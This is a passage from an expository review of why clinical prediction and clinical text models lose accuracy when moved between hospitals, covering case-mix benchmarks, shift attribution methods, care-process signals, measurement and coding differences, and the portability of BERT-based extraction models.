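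Nieboer and colleagues checked this with simulated data, where they could set the predictor's true effect. When they made patients more alike and kept the effect the same, AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the benchmark also fell, to 0.88 or 0.89. In another simulation, they made patients more varied but weakened the effect by a third. AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the benchmark was 0.96, which showed that the extra variety had hidden the model's error.

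Both patterns appeared in real patients. The researchers built a model of death within six months of a brain injury from one trial, using age, the patient's movement responses and the reaction of the pupils. It had an AUROC of 0.71, and they tested it on 14 other studies, including these three:

| Study | Measured AUROC | Benchmark if the model were correct | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
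| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The model's measured results were almost the same in SLIN and HIT II. The SLIN patients were more alike, and the model was about as good as it could be for them. Because the HIT II patients were more varied, the model should have scored higher than in development, but it scored lower. In APOE, the predictors separated patients much better than the model's predictions implied.

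The benchmark is calculated as if the model's predicted risks were correct, so it is too high when those predictions are too extreme. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* describes a version that first corrects the scores with the calibration intercept and slope measured at the new site. In the formula above, this multiplies σ by the calibration slope.

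### A test of 104 cardiovascular models

*Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, 2022) applied the benchmark on a large scale. It tested published models for heart failure, acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) and the risk of heart disease in healthy people on patients from 17 clinical trials. Only 104 of the 674 candidate models could be tested, usually because the trials had not recorded the variables that the others needed. Those 104 models were tested 158 times in total. Clinicians rated each trial's patients as related or distantly related to those used to develop the model.

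| Median result | All tests (158) | Related patients (57) | Distantly related patients (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at development | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Benchmark AUROC in the trial patients | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Measured AUROC in the trial patients | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Loss of advantage over guessing | 49% | 30% | 55% |
| Calibration slope | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in median AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 to the patients being more alike. They estimate the share at about two-thirds for related patients and half for distantly related ones. Theirs is the best figure to use, because development AUROCs were available for only 111 of the 158 tests, and subtracting medians taken from different sets of tests can mislead. Subtracting the medians puts the share at two-thirds, because a correct model would have scored 0.68 in the trials,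 so the case-mix part is the fall from 0.76 to 0.68. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) put it at about a third because they misread 0.68 as the models' external result after adjusting for case mix, which leaves only the 0.04 between 0.64 and 0.68 for case mix.

The balance between case mix and model error also varied by disease. For acute coronary syndrome, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the benchmark was 0.71, so case mix explained most of the loss. The full project report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, found that chronic heart failure models lost 55% of their advantage over guessing, through both case mix and model error. Heart failure models developed on few patients tended to fall furthest below their benchmark, which suggests overfitting. If so, some of the measured error would also have appeared in new patients from the original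 source.

The AUROC formula gives a rough idea of how different the trial patients were. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses it in reverse to estimate the spread of risk (σ) from a published AUROC. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a σ of about 1.0, and 0.68 to about 0.66, so the spread of predicted risk in the trials was about a third narrower. Multiplying 0.66 by the median calibration slope of 0.64 gives 0.42, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.62, close to the measured AUROC of 0.64.

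Trials probably exaggerate the role of case mix. Their strict entry criteria make trial patients more alike than the patients in a hospital's records, so Gulati and colleagues expected lower AUROCs. The trials also date from older periods of treatment, the models from 2015 or earlier, and the team used whichever trials were publicly available. The median loss of 49% is far above the 11% that Wessler and colleagues found in published validations, so it would be a mistake to expect a model to lose half its advantage at a new hospital.

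The team also tested whether using a model would lead to worse decisions than treating all patients the same way. In 120 of the 132 tests where they could assess this (91%), the model would have led to worse decisions at some threshold between half and twice the average risk. This is a harsh standard, since one bad threshold is enough to fail. At a threshold equal to the average risk, only 10 models (8%) did worse, and none did after the team corrected the predicted risks to fit the trial's patients.

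### Attributing a loss to each kind of shift

A benchmark summarises case mix through the prediction model's own score. Analysts can also compare the patients directly by training a membership model, which uses the predictors to classify each patient as belonging to the development or the validation data. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the two groups look alike, and if it is near 1, they barely overlap. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that such a model is usually a simple regression, which can miss complicated differences, and that analysts need the development data each time they train one. The model may also pick up differences that have no bearing on the outcome, so a high AUROC shows that the patients differ, but not that the difference caused the loss of accuracy.

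Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use a membership model to divide up the loss itself. They give the most weight to kinds of patient who are common in both datasets, and compare the model's errors on them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model misclassifies 20% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. Among the shared kinds of patient, it misclassifies 22% at A and 27% at B. The ten-point loss then has three parts:

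- Two points (20% to 22%) arise because the patients that A shares with B are harder to predict than A's average patient. This is a change in P(x).
- Five points (22% to 27%) arise because similar patients have different outcomes at the two hospitals. This is a change in P(y|x).
- Three points (27% to 30%) arise because B has patients who are rare at A and whom the model predicts badly. This is also a change in P(x).

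The method can measure a change in P(y|x) only among the types of patients that both hospitals treat. If B treats many people over 90 and A treats none, the data cannot show whether patients over 90 would have had the same outcomes at A.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a loss in accuracy among any number of changes, such as a change in age and a change in how age affects blood pressure. The share assigned to each change can depend on the order in which the analyst introduces them. If changing P(x) alone adds four points of error, changing P(y|x) alone adds five, and changing both adds ten, then P(x) accounts for four points when it comes first and five when it comes last. The method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages over all the orders, and assigns 4.5 points to P(x) and 5.5 to P(y|x).

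An average loss can also hide a group of patients for whom the model fails badly. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding such groups and testing which kind of shift is responsible. The paper uses readmission data on heart failure patients from an academic hospital and a safety-net hospital, which treats many people with little or no insurance. These data are closer to the problem in this field than the census records and satellite images that Cai and colleagues used in their tests.

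### What an unrecorded variable can hide

All these methods depend on which variables the hospitals record. Suppose that at two hospitals, A and B, frail patients have a 30% risk of dying and others have a 10% risk, but neither hospital records frailty. Among patients of the same age with the same laboratory results, 20% are frail at A and 60% at B, so their average risk is 14% at A and 22% at B. Patients with identical records die more often at B, which appears as a change in P(y|x). If both hospitals recorded frailty, the same difference would appear as a change in P(x), because the hospitals differ only in their mix of patients.

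Worse care at hospital B could produce the same figures as unrecorded frailty, but the remedy would be to improve care rather than to record frailty. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst has recorded every relevant variable and knows which ones affect which others. They show that the correct explanation for the same loss of accuracy can depend on whether the predictor causes the outcome or the outcome causes the predictor, and that analysts generally cannot tell which is true from data alone.

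Whether a difference between settings counts as case mix can depend on which variables the analyst chooses. Among patients the Wells score rated low-risk for blood clots, clots were more common in general practice than in hospital outpatient clinics. If x is the score alone, this is a change in P(y|x). Riley and colleagues (2016) nevertheless class it as a difference in case mix, because the two settings selected and defined patients with a suspected clot differently.

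The same problem affects the estimate that half of the loss in the 104 models came from case mix. If a trial excluded people with severe kidney disease and a model did not include kidney function, the exclusion could weaken the link between the model's other predictors and the outcome. The benchmark would count that as an error in the model, even though the choice of patients caused it. A hospital that suspects something similar would have to measure the missing variable, at least in a sample of patients from both places, before blaming the model.

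## Different records: how care practices, measurement and outcome definitions enter a model

Two hospitals could treat identical patients and still produce different records. Staff decide which tests to order and when, which device to use, how to code the result, and which patients to label as having had the outcome. A model trained at one hospital learns patterns that reflect these habits as well as the patients' illnesses. At a hospital with different habits, the same entry in a record can correspond to a different risk, so P(y|x) can change even when the patients are the same.

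Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe an X-ray example that shows how much a model can depend on care practices. A neural network that detects hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random test split. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, recent falls and pain, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

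### What a test order reveals

As with the blood culture described earlier, a test order carries information before the result comes back. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information orders carry. They tried to predict three-year survival for all 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in one year. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they separated the result from the timing of the order: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind.

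After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had a test was associated with survival, whatever the result, for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups. Among the 174 tests where the result or the circumstances of testing helped predict survival, the circumstances were the better predictor for 118 (68%).

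Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one. Most patients whom doctors see in the middle of the night are sick, so needing the test at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon.

Agniel and colleagues looked at one test at a time, which favours the circumstances of testing over the result, because a single result gives little information about a patient. Results predict better when a model can use the whole record. In a later analysis of 305,732 admissions to the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-IV data, a model that used laboratory values and vital signs predicted death with an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.905 for a model that used only the pattern of test orders. For sepsis, the AUROCs were nearly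 equal, at 0.924 and 0.912.

The meaning of a test order depends on local routine. Hospitals commonly draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds three to four hours later, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. Patients with alarming symptoms may have tests at any hour. A 4 am sample is therefore a warning sign at a hospital that tests only emergencies at that hour, but it means much less where staff start routine blood draws at four.

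Hospitals also differ in how often they order a given test. In data from two American teaching hospitals, 66% of intensive-care stays in Boston had a lactate measurement in the first 24 hours, compared with 11% in Memphis. Among patients without one, 5% in Boston and 11% in Memphis went on to need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. A model trained in Boston could learn to treat a missing lactate result as reassuring, which would be a mistake in Memphis.

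### Gaps in the record, from one hospital to many

Statisticians call such gaps informative missingness, because the absence of a value is itself evidence about the patient. Developers often use this evidence by adding a missing-value indicator, a yes-or-no input that records whether staff measured something. This tends to work at the hospital that built the model. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested several ways of filling gaps in a model that predicts bloodstream infections caused by central lines, tubes that staff place in a large vein. The methods generally did better with indicators than without, and filling the gaps added very little to what the indicators provided.

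*Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* describes a model that relies on tests that are routine after a stem-cell transplant, such as C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. In MIMIC-IV, many transplant patients had no C-reactive protein result because intensive-care doctors order the test only when they see a need for it.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these patterns transfer. Pike built three models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. The first used mainly the latest value of each measurement. The second added how values had changed over the 48 hours, and the third added how often and when staff had taken the measurements. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from the Boston hospital,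 then tested them on 21,682 later patients there and 43,878 eICU patients at 204 other hospitals.

| Information the model used | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes over time improved predictions in both Boston and eICU, but timing and frequency helped only in Boston. Results varied considerably across the eICU hospitals, with the third model predicting better than the second at 48% of them and worse at the rest. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, the extra information made predictions slightly worse overall. The effects were small, with AUROC rising by 0.006 in Boston and falling by 0.001 in eICU.

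Pike cites two other 2026 studies with similar findings. One found that features of this kind made models predicting death from sepsis transfer less well. The other found that such features added little to the prediction of kidney injury when a model already included changes over time.

### Treatment as a predictor

Treatments can reveal even more about a suspected diagnosis than test orders do. For example, doctors may start antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis. Sun, Depraetere and colleagues (2021), in *A scalable approach for developing clinical risk prediction applications in different hospitals*, removed inputs that could appear after the illness had begun. They needed a separate list for each outcome (delirium, sepsis and kidney injury), because an input that reveals one diagnosis may be ordinary evidence for another.

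Even when the timing is correct, an antibiotic prescription can predict sepsis differently at another hospital because prescribing habits differ. In an invented example, 640 of 10,000 patients at a hospital develop sepsis. Doctors there have already prescribed antibiotics to 70% of those patients and to 7% of everyone else, so a patient with a prescription has a 41% risk of sepsis. A second hospital has the same number of sepsis cases and treats them the same way, but it also gives antibiotics before most operations, so 30% of its other patients have a prescription. A patient with a prescription there has a 14% risk. A model from the first hospital would raise alarms about surgical patients who don't have sepsis.

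Treatments also change what other measurements mean. In the Boston and Memphis data, models trained on ordinary wards learned a different relationship between breathing rate and the need for vasopressors than models trained in intensive care. The researchers thought ventilators were the likely reason, because a machine partly sets the breathing rate of many intensive-care patients. For a patient on a ventilator, a rate of 16 breaths a minute may reflect the machine's setting rather than good health.

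### Devices, assays and charting

Laboratories buy test kits from different manufacturers, and nurses take blood pressure in different ways. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022) simulated how such differences affect a model's performance in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*. They generated data for a million people with a single predictor, built a survival model, and changed how the predictor was measured when the model was applied.

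AUROC was 0.74 with the original measurement and ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 across all the changes, with random error causing most of the drop. A constant shift, such as a device that always reads slightly high, barely affected AUROC but made the predicted risks wrong on average. In the worst scenarios, the model was less accurate than assigning everyone the average risk. Luijken and colleagues give the example of a diabetes model that researchers tested with measured height and weight, but that clinics might run on what patients report. If people understate their weight, the predicted risks will be too low.

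Van Calster and colleagues point out that better measurement can also harm a model's predictions, because the model's weights suit the measurements it learned from. A predictor with a lot of random error gets a smaller weight, which is correct as long as the error stays the same. In an invented example, an average patient has a 10% risk, and each unit of a blood marker adds 1 to the log-odds. The development hospital's readings are so noisy that their errors vary as much as the true values do.

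At that hospital, when a reading is two units above average, the true value averages only one unit above. Patients with that reading have a risk of about 25%, which a well-built model will predict. The new hospital has a precise device, so the true value is two units above average for the same reading, and the risk is 45%. The model still predicts 25%. For patients two units below average, it predicts about 5% when the actual risk is 1.5%. The model would rank patients better than it did at the original hospital because the readings are more accurate, so its AUROC would rise. But its predictions would be too close together (a calibration slope above 1), which AUROC does not measure.

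Hospitals also chart at very different rates. *TWICE* (2026) describes an intensive-care forecasting model built at MGB, a Boston hospital system. At each prediction, a comparison model had an average of 154 recorded values from summaries of the previous 24 hours at MGB, 84 in MIMIC-IV and 55 in eICU. Staff habits may not account for the whole gap, since some values could have been lost when the team converted the databases to a common format.

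### The same field with another meaning

When a team matches a model's inputs to a new hospital's records, fields with the same name can hold different data. A column labelled "oxygen saturation" might contain finger-clip readings taken every few minutes at one hospital and a few blood-sample results a day at another.

Even hospitals that use the same record system can code data differently, as Sun and colleagues found for laboratory tests and vital signs at four German hospitals that all used ORBIS. One of them, a psychiatric hospital, didn't record vital signs or medication in the system. The team trained a separate model at each hospital to avoid matching codes, and reduced each laboratory result to low, normal or high. At one hospital, the delirium model from their development site did much worse than the local one, especially on the day of admission, although the comparison can't separate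 the effect of the codes from other differences between the hospitals.

The unit of analysis can also differ between databases. In the *TWICE* data from MIMIC-IV, a transfer between intensive-care units starts a new stay, so 3,884 patients produced 5,245 stays. The software that converted eICU treated every hospital stay as a new person, so the team had to regroup the stays by patient before testing.

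Some variables can't be matched. Pike left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is, because Boston and eICU differed in which parts of the score they recorded and how they coded them. Pike also left out ventilation, because eICU had no comparable definition of when a patient was on a ventilator. Both are important signs of how ill a patient is. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost without one of them. A model of death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.852 in the 35,321 eICU stays with a recorded coma score, and 0.775 in the 19,375 stays without one.

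The patients without a score were probably not inherently harder to predict, because APACHE IVa, an established intensive-care risk score that records its own neurological assessment, did about equally well in both groups (0.788 and 0.795). Poor results are also not always caused by the way variables were matched. An earlier version of the same model had a median AUROC of 0.730 across 115 eICU hospitals, while a simpler tree-based method given the same matched variables reached 0.817.

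When an external dataset lacks some of a model's variables, teams often drop them and retrain. The kidney injury model in *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* used predictors that MIMIC-IV doesn't have, so its developers retrained it on the variables found in both sources and tested that version. This test provides little evidence about how well the full model would perform.

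### Outcomes that hospitals define differently

Accuracy is measured by comparing predictions with outcome labels, so a change in labelling changes measured accuracy even if the model and the patients stay the same. Labels often come from billing codes, which depend on financial incentives as well as illness. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which doctors diagnosed far more new cases of depression once there was a financial incentive to screen for it. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, an expensive fluid for patients in shock. Because albumin raises the cost of a stay, patients who receive it are more likely to get a sepsis code, while among patients on cheaper fluids only the most severe cases get one.

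When coders miss cases, the effect on measured accuracy depends on which ones they miss. Suppose a sepsis model has a true AUROC of 0.80 and perfect calibration at a new hospital, where 640 of 10,000 patients have sepsis but only 320 get a code for it. If coders miss cases at random, the 320 uncoded patients are counted with the 9,360 who don't have sepsis, and measured AUROC falls only to 0.79. The model will appear to predict twice as many cases as occur, and its PPV will appear to halve. If coders miss mainly the mild cases, measured AUROC could rise, because severe cases are easier to rank above patients without sepsis. A team that saw only these results could easily halve the model's predicted risks when they were already correct.

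Clinical definitions vary too. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium models whose teams used at least ten methods to identify delirium, from structured bedside tests to reading old charts. Some checked once a day and others more often, and the share of patients with delirium varied widely as a result. Experts also disagree when they apply the same definition. When seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52.

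Outcomes defined by laboratory results depend on how often staff measure. The standard criteria for acute kidney injury include a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours. If a patient's creatinine is 1.0 on Monday, 1.4 on Wednesday and 1.0 again on Friday, a hospital that tests every day will record a kidney injury, but one that tests only on Monday and Friday will not. Researchers usually exclude patients with too few measurements, but the minimum varies. One kidney injury study required at least three creatinine results, while the developers who tested their model on MIMIC-IV required two. Both rules select for sicker patients, who are tested more often. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, those with severe, life-threatening illness had five times as many days with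 laboratory results as healthy patients.

### Should developers drop care-process signals?

Mismatched units and codes are errors to remove. It is harder to judge whether a model should use test orders and charting frequency, because they contain real information about patients. Agniel and colleagues cite research in which patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. The nurses presumably checked these patients more often because they had noticed something wrong.

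Those who favor dropping these signals argue that physiology varies little between hospitals, while routines differ everywhere and can change overnight with a new policy. A model that relies on staff's suspicions also gives them less new information. Opponents reply that a hospital building a model for its own wards gains nothing from making it work elsewhere, and would lose accuracy by dropping the signals.

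The gain in accuracy from adding test-ordering patterns to laboratory values and vital signs depends on the type of model. In the analysis of 305,732 Boston admissions, adding them raised AUROC by 0.002 for death, 0.002 for sepsis and 0.006 for kidney injury with a tree-based method, and by 0.005, 0.015 and 0.019 with logistic regression. Tree-based methods may gain less because they can often use the pattern of missing values directly. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (2026) makes this point about XGBoost, a widely used tree-based method.

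Deleting the indicator columns may therefore not remove the signal, and filling in missing values doesn't reliably remove it either. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, researchers estimated the missing values of 39 laboratory measurements before making predictions, but noted that some information about what had been measured still reached the model.

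The researchers with the Boston and Memphis data built logistic regressions to predict which patients would need vasopressors within the next 1 to 12 hours. The three cohorts were intensive care patients in Boston, intensive care patients in Memphis and general ward patients in Memphis. Some models used only age, vital signs and laboratory values, some used only indicators of which measurements staff had recently taken, and some used both.

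Models with both kinds of input always did best where they were developed. Models with only the indicators did badly elsewhere, and the Boston version often did no better than chance in Memphis. When applied across the two Memphis cohorts, the combined models beat the models without indicators in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the combined Boston models did better in only 2 of 24 when applied in Memphis. Each set of 24 covers the same patients at 12 prediction times, so the comparisons are far from independent. Indicators seem to help when the two places work in similar ways and to hurt when they don't.

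The researchers then trained the model with the indicators but ignored those terms when making predictions. For the Boston model, this gave the best results in Memphis, often better than a model that had never used indicators. The indicators probably captured some of the local habits during training, so those habits distorted the weights on the physiological variables less. The Boston model trained without indicators had learned an odd relationship between blood pressure and risk, but the one trained with them associated low blood pressure with higher risk. The benefit was much less clear for the Memphis models. Removing terms from a formula also shifts every predicted risk, so a hospital would have to recalibrate such a model before setting an alert threshold.

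Pike's results suggest that training on many hospitals could also help models work at new ones. When Pike trained the models on eICU, including the timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions both at eICU hospitals kept out of training and in Boston. The benefit remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the original Boston set, so the number of patients doesn't explain it. Adding the later Boston patients to the Boston training set produced no clear benefit in eICU. The variety of hospitals seems to matter more than the number of patients, perhaps because a model trained on many routines can't rely on any one of them. But eICU differs from the Boston data in other ways too, and Pike acknowledges that the study can't separate their effects.

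Variety has limits when charting becomes much sparser. Pike randomly deleted three-quarters of the measurements from eICU records, and the model that used timing and frequency became worse than the one without them. It became the better model again after retraining on equally thin records, so timing and frequency were still informative, but their meaning had changed. The retrained model was then worse on complete records. A hospital that moves from hourly to four-hourly observations could therefore make such a model's predictions worse even if its patients stayed the same. A developer who keeps these signals should thin the test records in the same way to find out in advance how large a change the model can tolerate.

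## Clinical text models at new hospitals

Free-text notes differ between hospitals even more than coded fields do. A team can convert creatinine between units with a single multiplication, but no such conversion exists between the ways doctors at different hospitals describe the same patient.

Clinical text models either extract information or make predictions. An extraction model finds facts recorded in a note, such as whether the patient smokes or how large a tumour is. A prediction model uses the note to estimate the risk of a future event, such as a readmission. The answer to an extraction question is already in the text, so when accuracy falls at a new hospital, the cause is usually a difference in the language of the notes. Prediction also depends on the hospital's patients and practices, so a model could interpret every note at a new hospital correctly and still predict badly.

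### How researchers score extraction

Extraction studies usually report F1, which combines precision (another name for PPV) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 tumour sizes, and a model marks 90 phrases as tumour sizes, of which 72 are right. Its precision is 0.80 (72 of 90), its recall is 0.72 (72 of 100) and its F1 is 0.76. Strict matching requires the model to mark exactly the right words, while lenient matching accepts an overlap, so "2.3 cm mass" matches "2.3 cm". When a model looks for several kinds of item, micro-F1 pools all the items, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each kind, so rare kinds count as much as common ones.

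Like PPV, F1 depends on how common the item is. Suppose a model that detects diabetes in notes has a recall of 0.90 and wrongly flags 5% of patients without diabetes. If 400 of 1,000 notes come from patients with diabetes, its F1 is 0.91. If only 50 do, its F1 is 0.63, even though its recall and false positive rate are the same. A lower F1 at a new hospital can therefore reflect its case mix.

### What differs in the text

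Many clinical notes include headings, checkboxes and stock sentences that software inserts when a doctor chooses a template. If a hospital's template prints "Tobacco use: current / former / never" in every note, a system that searches for "current" near "tobacco" will label every patient a smoker. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* examined how notes describe everyday abilities such as washing and dressing. Two institutions relied heavily on standard assessment forms and a third did not, and the wording around the forms had little in common across institutions.

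*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* describes a network of US institutions that shared methods for finding patients with particular conditions. Adding a search of clinical notes generally improved the methods, both at the institutions that built them and at those that tested them. But the researchers warn that accuracy may vary between sites because hospitals name and organise their documents differently. Standard document names would not fully solve this, since the templates inside the documents would still differ.

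The order of sections in a note matters when a model can process only part of it. Many older language models accept at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The admission notes in one New York dataset average about 1,200 words, so such a model can process less than half of a typical note. If it starts from the top, it gets only what the hospital puts first.

Notes also contain many negative statements, since doctors record what they have ruled out. NegEx, a simple rule-based tool, detects these by searching for phrases that signal absence. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (Khambete, Su and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which NegEx missed terms such as "afebrile" (without fever), which some hospital systems use more than others. Abbreviations cause similar trouble. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis,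 mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate, and its most likely meaning depends on the department.

Khambete and colleagues measured how medical specialty affects model performance within one hospital. They used 2,955 sentences that mention a disease, taken from the Boston intensive-care notes in MIMIC-III. Doctors labelled each sentence by whether the patient had the disease, did not have it, or might have it. The diseases came from cancer medicine, cardiology and lung medicine. Models trained on one specialty had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on other sentences from that specialty, 0.87 on test sets that mixed it with others, and 0.83 on specialties not used in training.

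Accuracy was higher when the training and test sentences were more alike in meaning, though similarity explained only about a third of the variation. Models trained on more specialties did better on every test set, even though the number of training sentences stayed about the same. The hospital, its record system and many of the note templates were the same throughout, so the loss of 0.09 came from moving between specialties alone. A new hospital could also differ in its record system and templates.

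### Rule-based systems

The earliest systems that researchers moved between hospitals used hand-written rules. A team at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota wrote rules that search children's notes for a fixed set of asthma criteria. *Early Identification of Childhood Asthma* reports that at a hospital in another state, with a different record system, 89% of the children the rules flagged had asthma, and 97% of the children they did not flag did not have it.

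Those figures probably describe an adapted system. *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* reports that the team reviewed the charts of 595 children at the second hospital, Sanford Children's, and set aside half for adapting the rules. *A Cross-institutional Evaluation on Breast Cancer Phenotyping NLP Algorithms* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which an asthma system's accuracy dropped significantly at an outside hospital because of differences in documentation. It also cites a system for finding a family history of pancreatic cancer, which transferred well as long as its rules stayed simple and the new hospital could update them.

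A system for finding social problems in clinical notes seems to have needed little adaptation to work in a new place. Researchers at Indiana University and the Regenstrief Institute built it to search for words and phrases that indicate housing or financial need, such as the lack of a permanent address. Eddy reports in *AI NLP models extract SDOH data from clinical notes* that they applied it to more than six million notes from patients in Florida and found it highly accurate. They had to allow for local templates and the vocabulary of newly emerging diseases. The accuracy claim comes from the system's developers, but it is plausible because doctors have only a few common ways of writing that someone has nowhere to live.

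### Removing names from notes

Before a hospital shares notes with outside researchers, it usually has to remove names, dates, addresses and other identifiers. This is an extraction task, and each missed identifier can expose a patient. In *A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network on notes from Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital system, and tested it at the University of Florida.

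| Model | Strict F1 | Share of identifiers found, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on Boston notes | 0.955 | 95.0% |
| Boston model, unchanged, on Florida notes | 0.857 | 86.5% |
| Boston model after further training on 233 Florida notes | 0.929 | 94.0% |

The 200 Florida test notes contained 3,200 identifiers. The unchanged model missed about 430, or about two per note, and the adapted model missed about 190, or about one per note. The adapted model had features that the unchanged one lacked, including lists of names of people and health providers at the Florida hospital. Adding these features without the training notes raised the strict F1 only from 0.857 to 0.874, so most of the improvement came from the 233 Florida training notes. A model trained on those notes alone reached 0.920, nearly as good as the adapted model.

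Hospitals rarely share clinical notes with outsiders because they can't be sure that software has removed every identifier. This also limits the evidence about other text models, and it is why researchers can't test a text model at the 208 eICU hospitals.

### Pretrained models: cancer and epilepsy

From about 2019, researchers replaced most of these systems with pretrained language models, of which BERT was the most widely used. Developers first pretrain such a model on a very large body of text by hiding some of the words and having it predict them, which requires no labels. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that people have labelled for the task.

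Zhou and colleagues studied how well CancerBERT, a model they built at the University of Minnesota, transfers to another hospital. It extracts eight facts about a breast cancer from clinical text, including its size, stage and hormone receptor status. They labelled 161 documents from the Mayo Clinic, used about 110 for further training and tuning, and kept the rest for testing. They compared CancerBERT with two older methods and with a BERT model pretrained on general text.

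| Model | Micro-F1 at Mayo, unchanged | After further training on Mayo documents |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional random field (older statistical method) | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| BiLSTM-CRF (older neural network) | 0.785 | 0.893 |
| General BERT | 0.843 | 0.905 |
| CancerBERT from Minnesota | 0.864 | 0.925 |
| CancerBERT built entirely at Mayo | n/a | 0.932 |

The last model was pretrained on about five million Mayo documents, and it beat the adapted Minnesota model by only 0.007, or about 0.4 more facts found per patient out of 37. Pretraining on one hospital's notes therefore seems to carry over well to another, and a hospital can gain most of the benefit by labelling around a hundred documents. However, this evidence covers only one disease at two institutions in the same state, and the test set had only about 50 documents.

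The study also helps explain why some facts are easier to find at a new hospital than others. Zhou and colleagues scored the similarity of the two institutions' vocabularies on a scale where 1 means identical. The notes as a whole scored 0.54, but the phrases for the eight cancer facts averaged 0.91. Doctors at both places write "ER positive" or "stage II" in much the same way but describe a tumour's size and position in hundreds of ways. The unchanged CancerBERT had an F1 of 0.94 for hormone receptor type, but 0.75 for size and 0.71 for position.

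In another test, the team replaced the cancer phrases in Minnesota notes with ones that appeared only in the Mayo documents. CancerBERT's micro-F1 was 0.62 on these altered notes, compared with 0.35 and 0.21 for the older methods. The older methods had mostly memorised the phrases. CancerBERT also used the surrounding words, although it too depended heavily on having seen a phrase before.

In a study of epilepsy notes, model performance depended at least as much on the note writer's specialty as on the institution. Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, fine-tuned BERT models on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. One task was to decide whether the patient had recently been free of seizures, still had them, or could not be classified. Agreement with human readers fell by 17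 percentage points on notes by other neurologists, and by another 12 on notes by doctors outside neurology. Agreement fell by 12 points on notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan.

Non-specialists' notes were much harder for the models than for people. Two readers agreed as often on neurologists' notes as on epilepsy specialists' notes, and only slightly less often on notes by other non-specialists. The models did worse when a note's wording differed more from that of the training notes. An epilepsy specialist's note is mostly about epilepsy, while a cardiologist may mention a seizure in one line and then go back to discussing the heart.

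Xie and colleagues also had the models copy out the phrase that gives the seizure frequency. On this task, F1 was 0.12 higher on notes from outside neurology because only 7% of those notes gave a frequency, compared with 36% of the specialists' notes, and the models scored well by correctly returning no answer. Among notes that did contain the answer, F1 was at least 0.11 lower outside neurology, both on this task and on finding the date of the last seizure.

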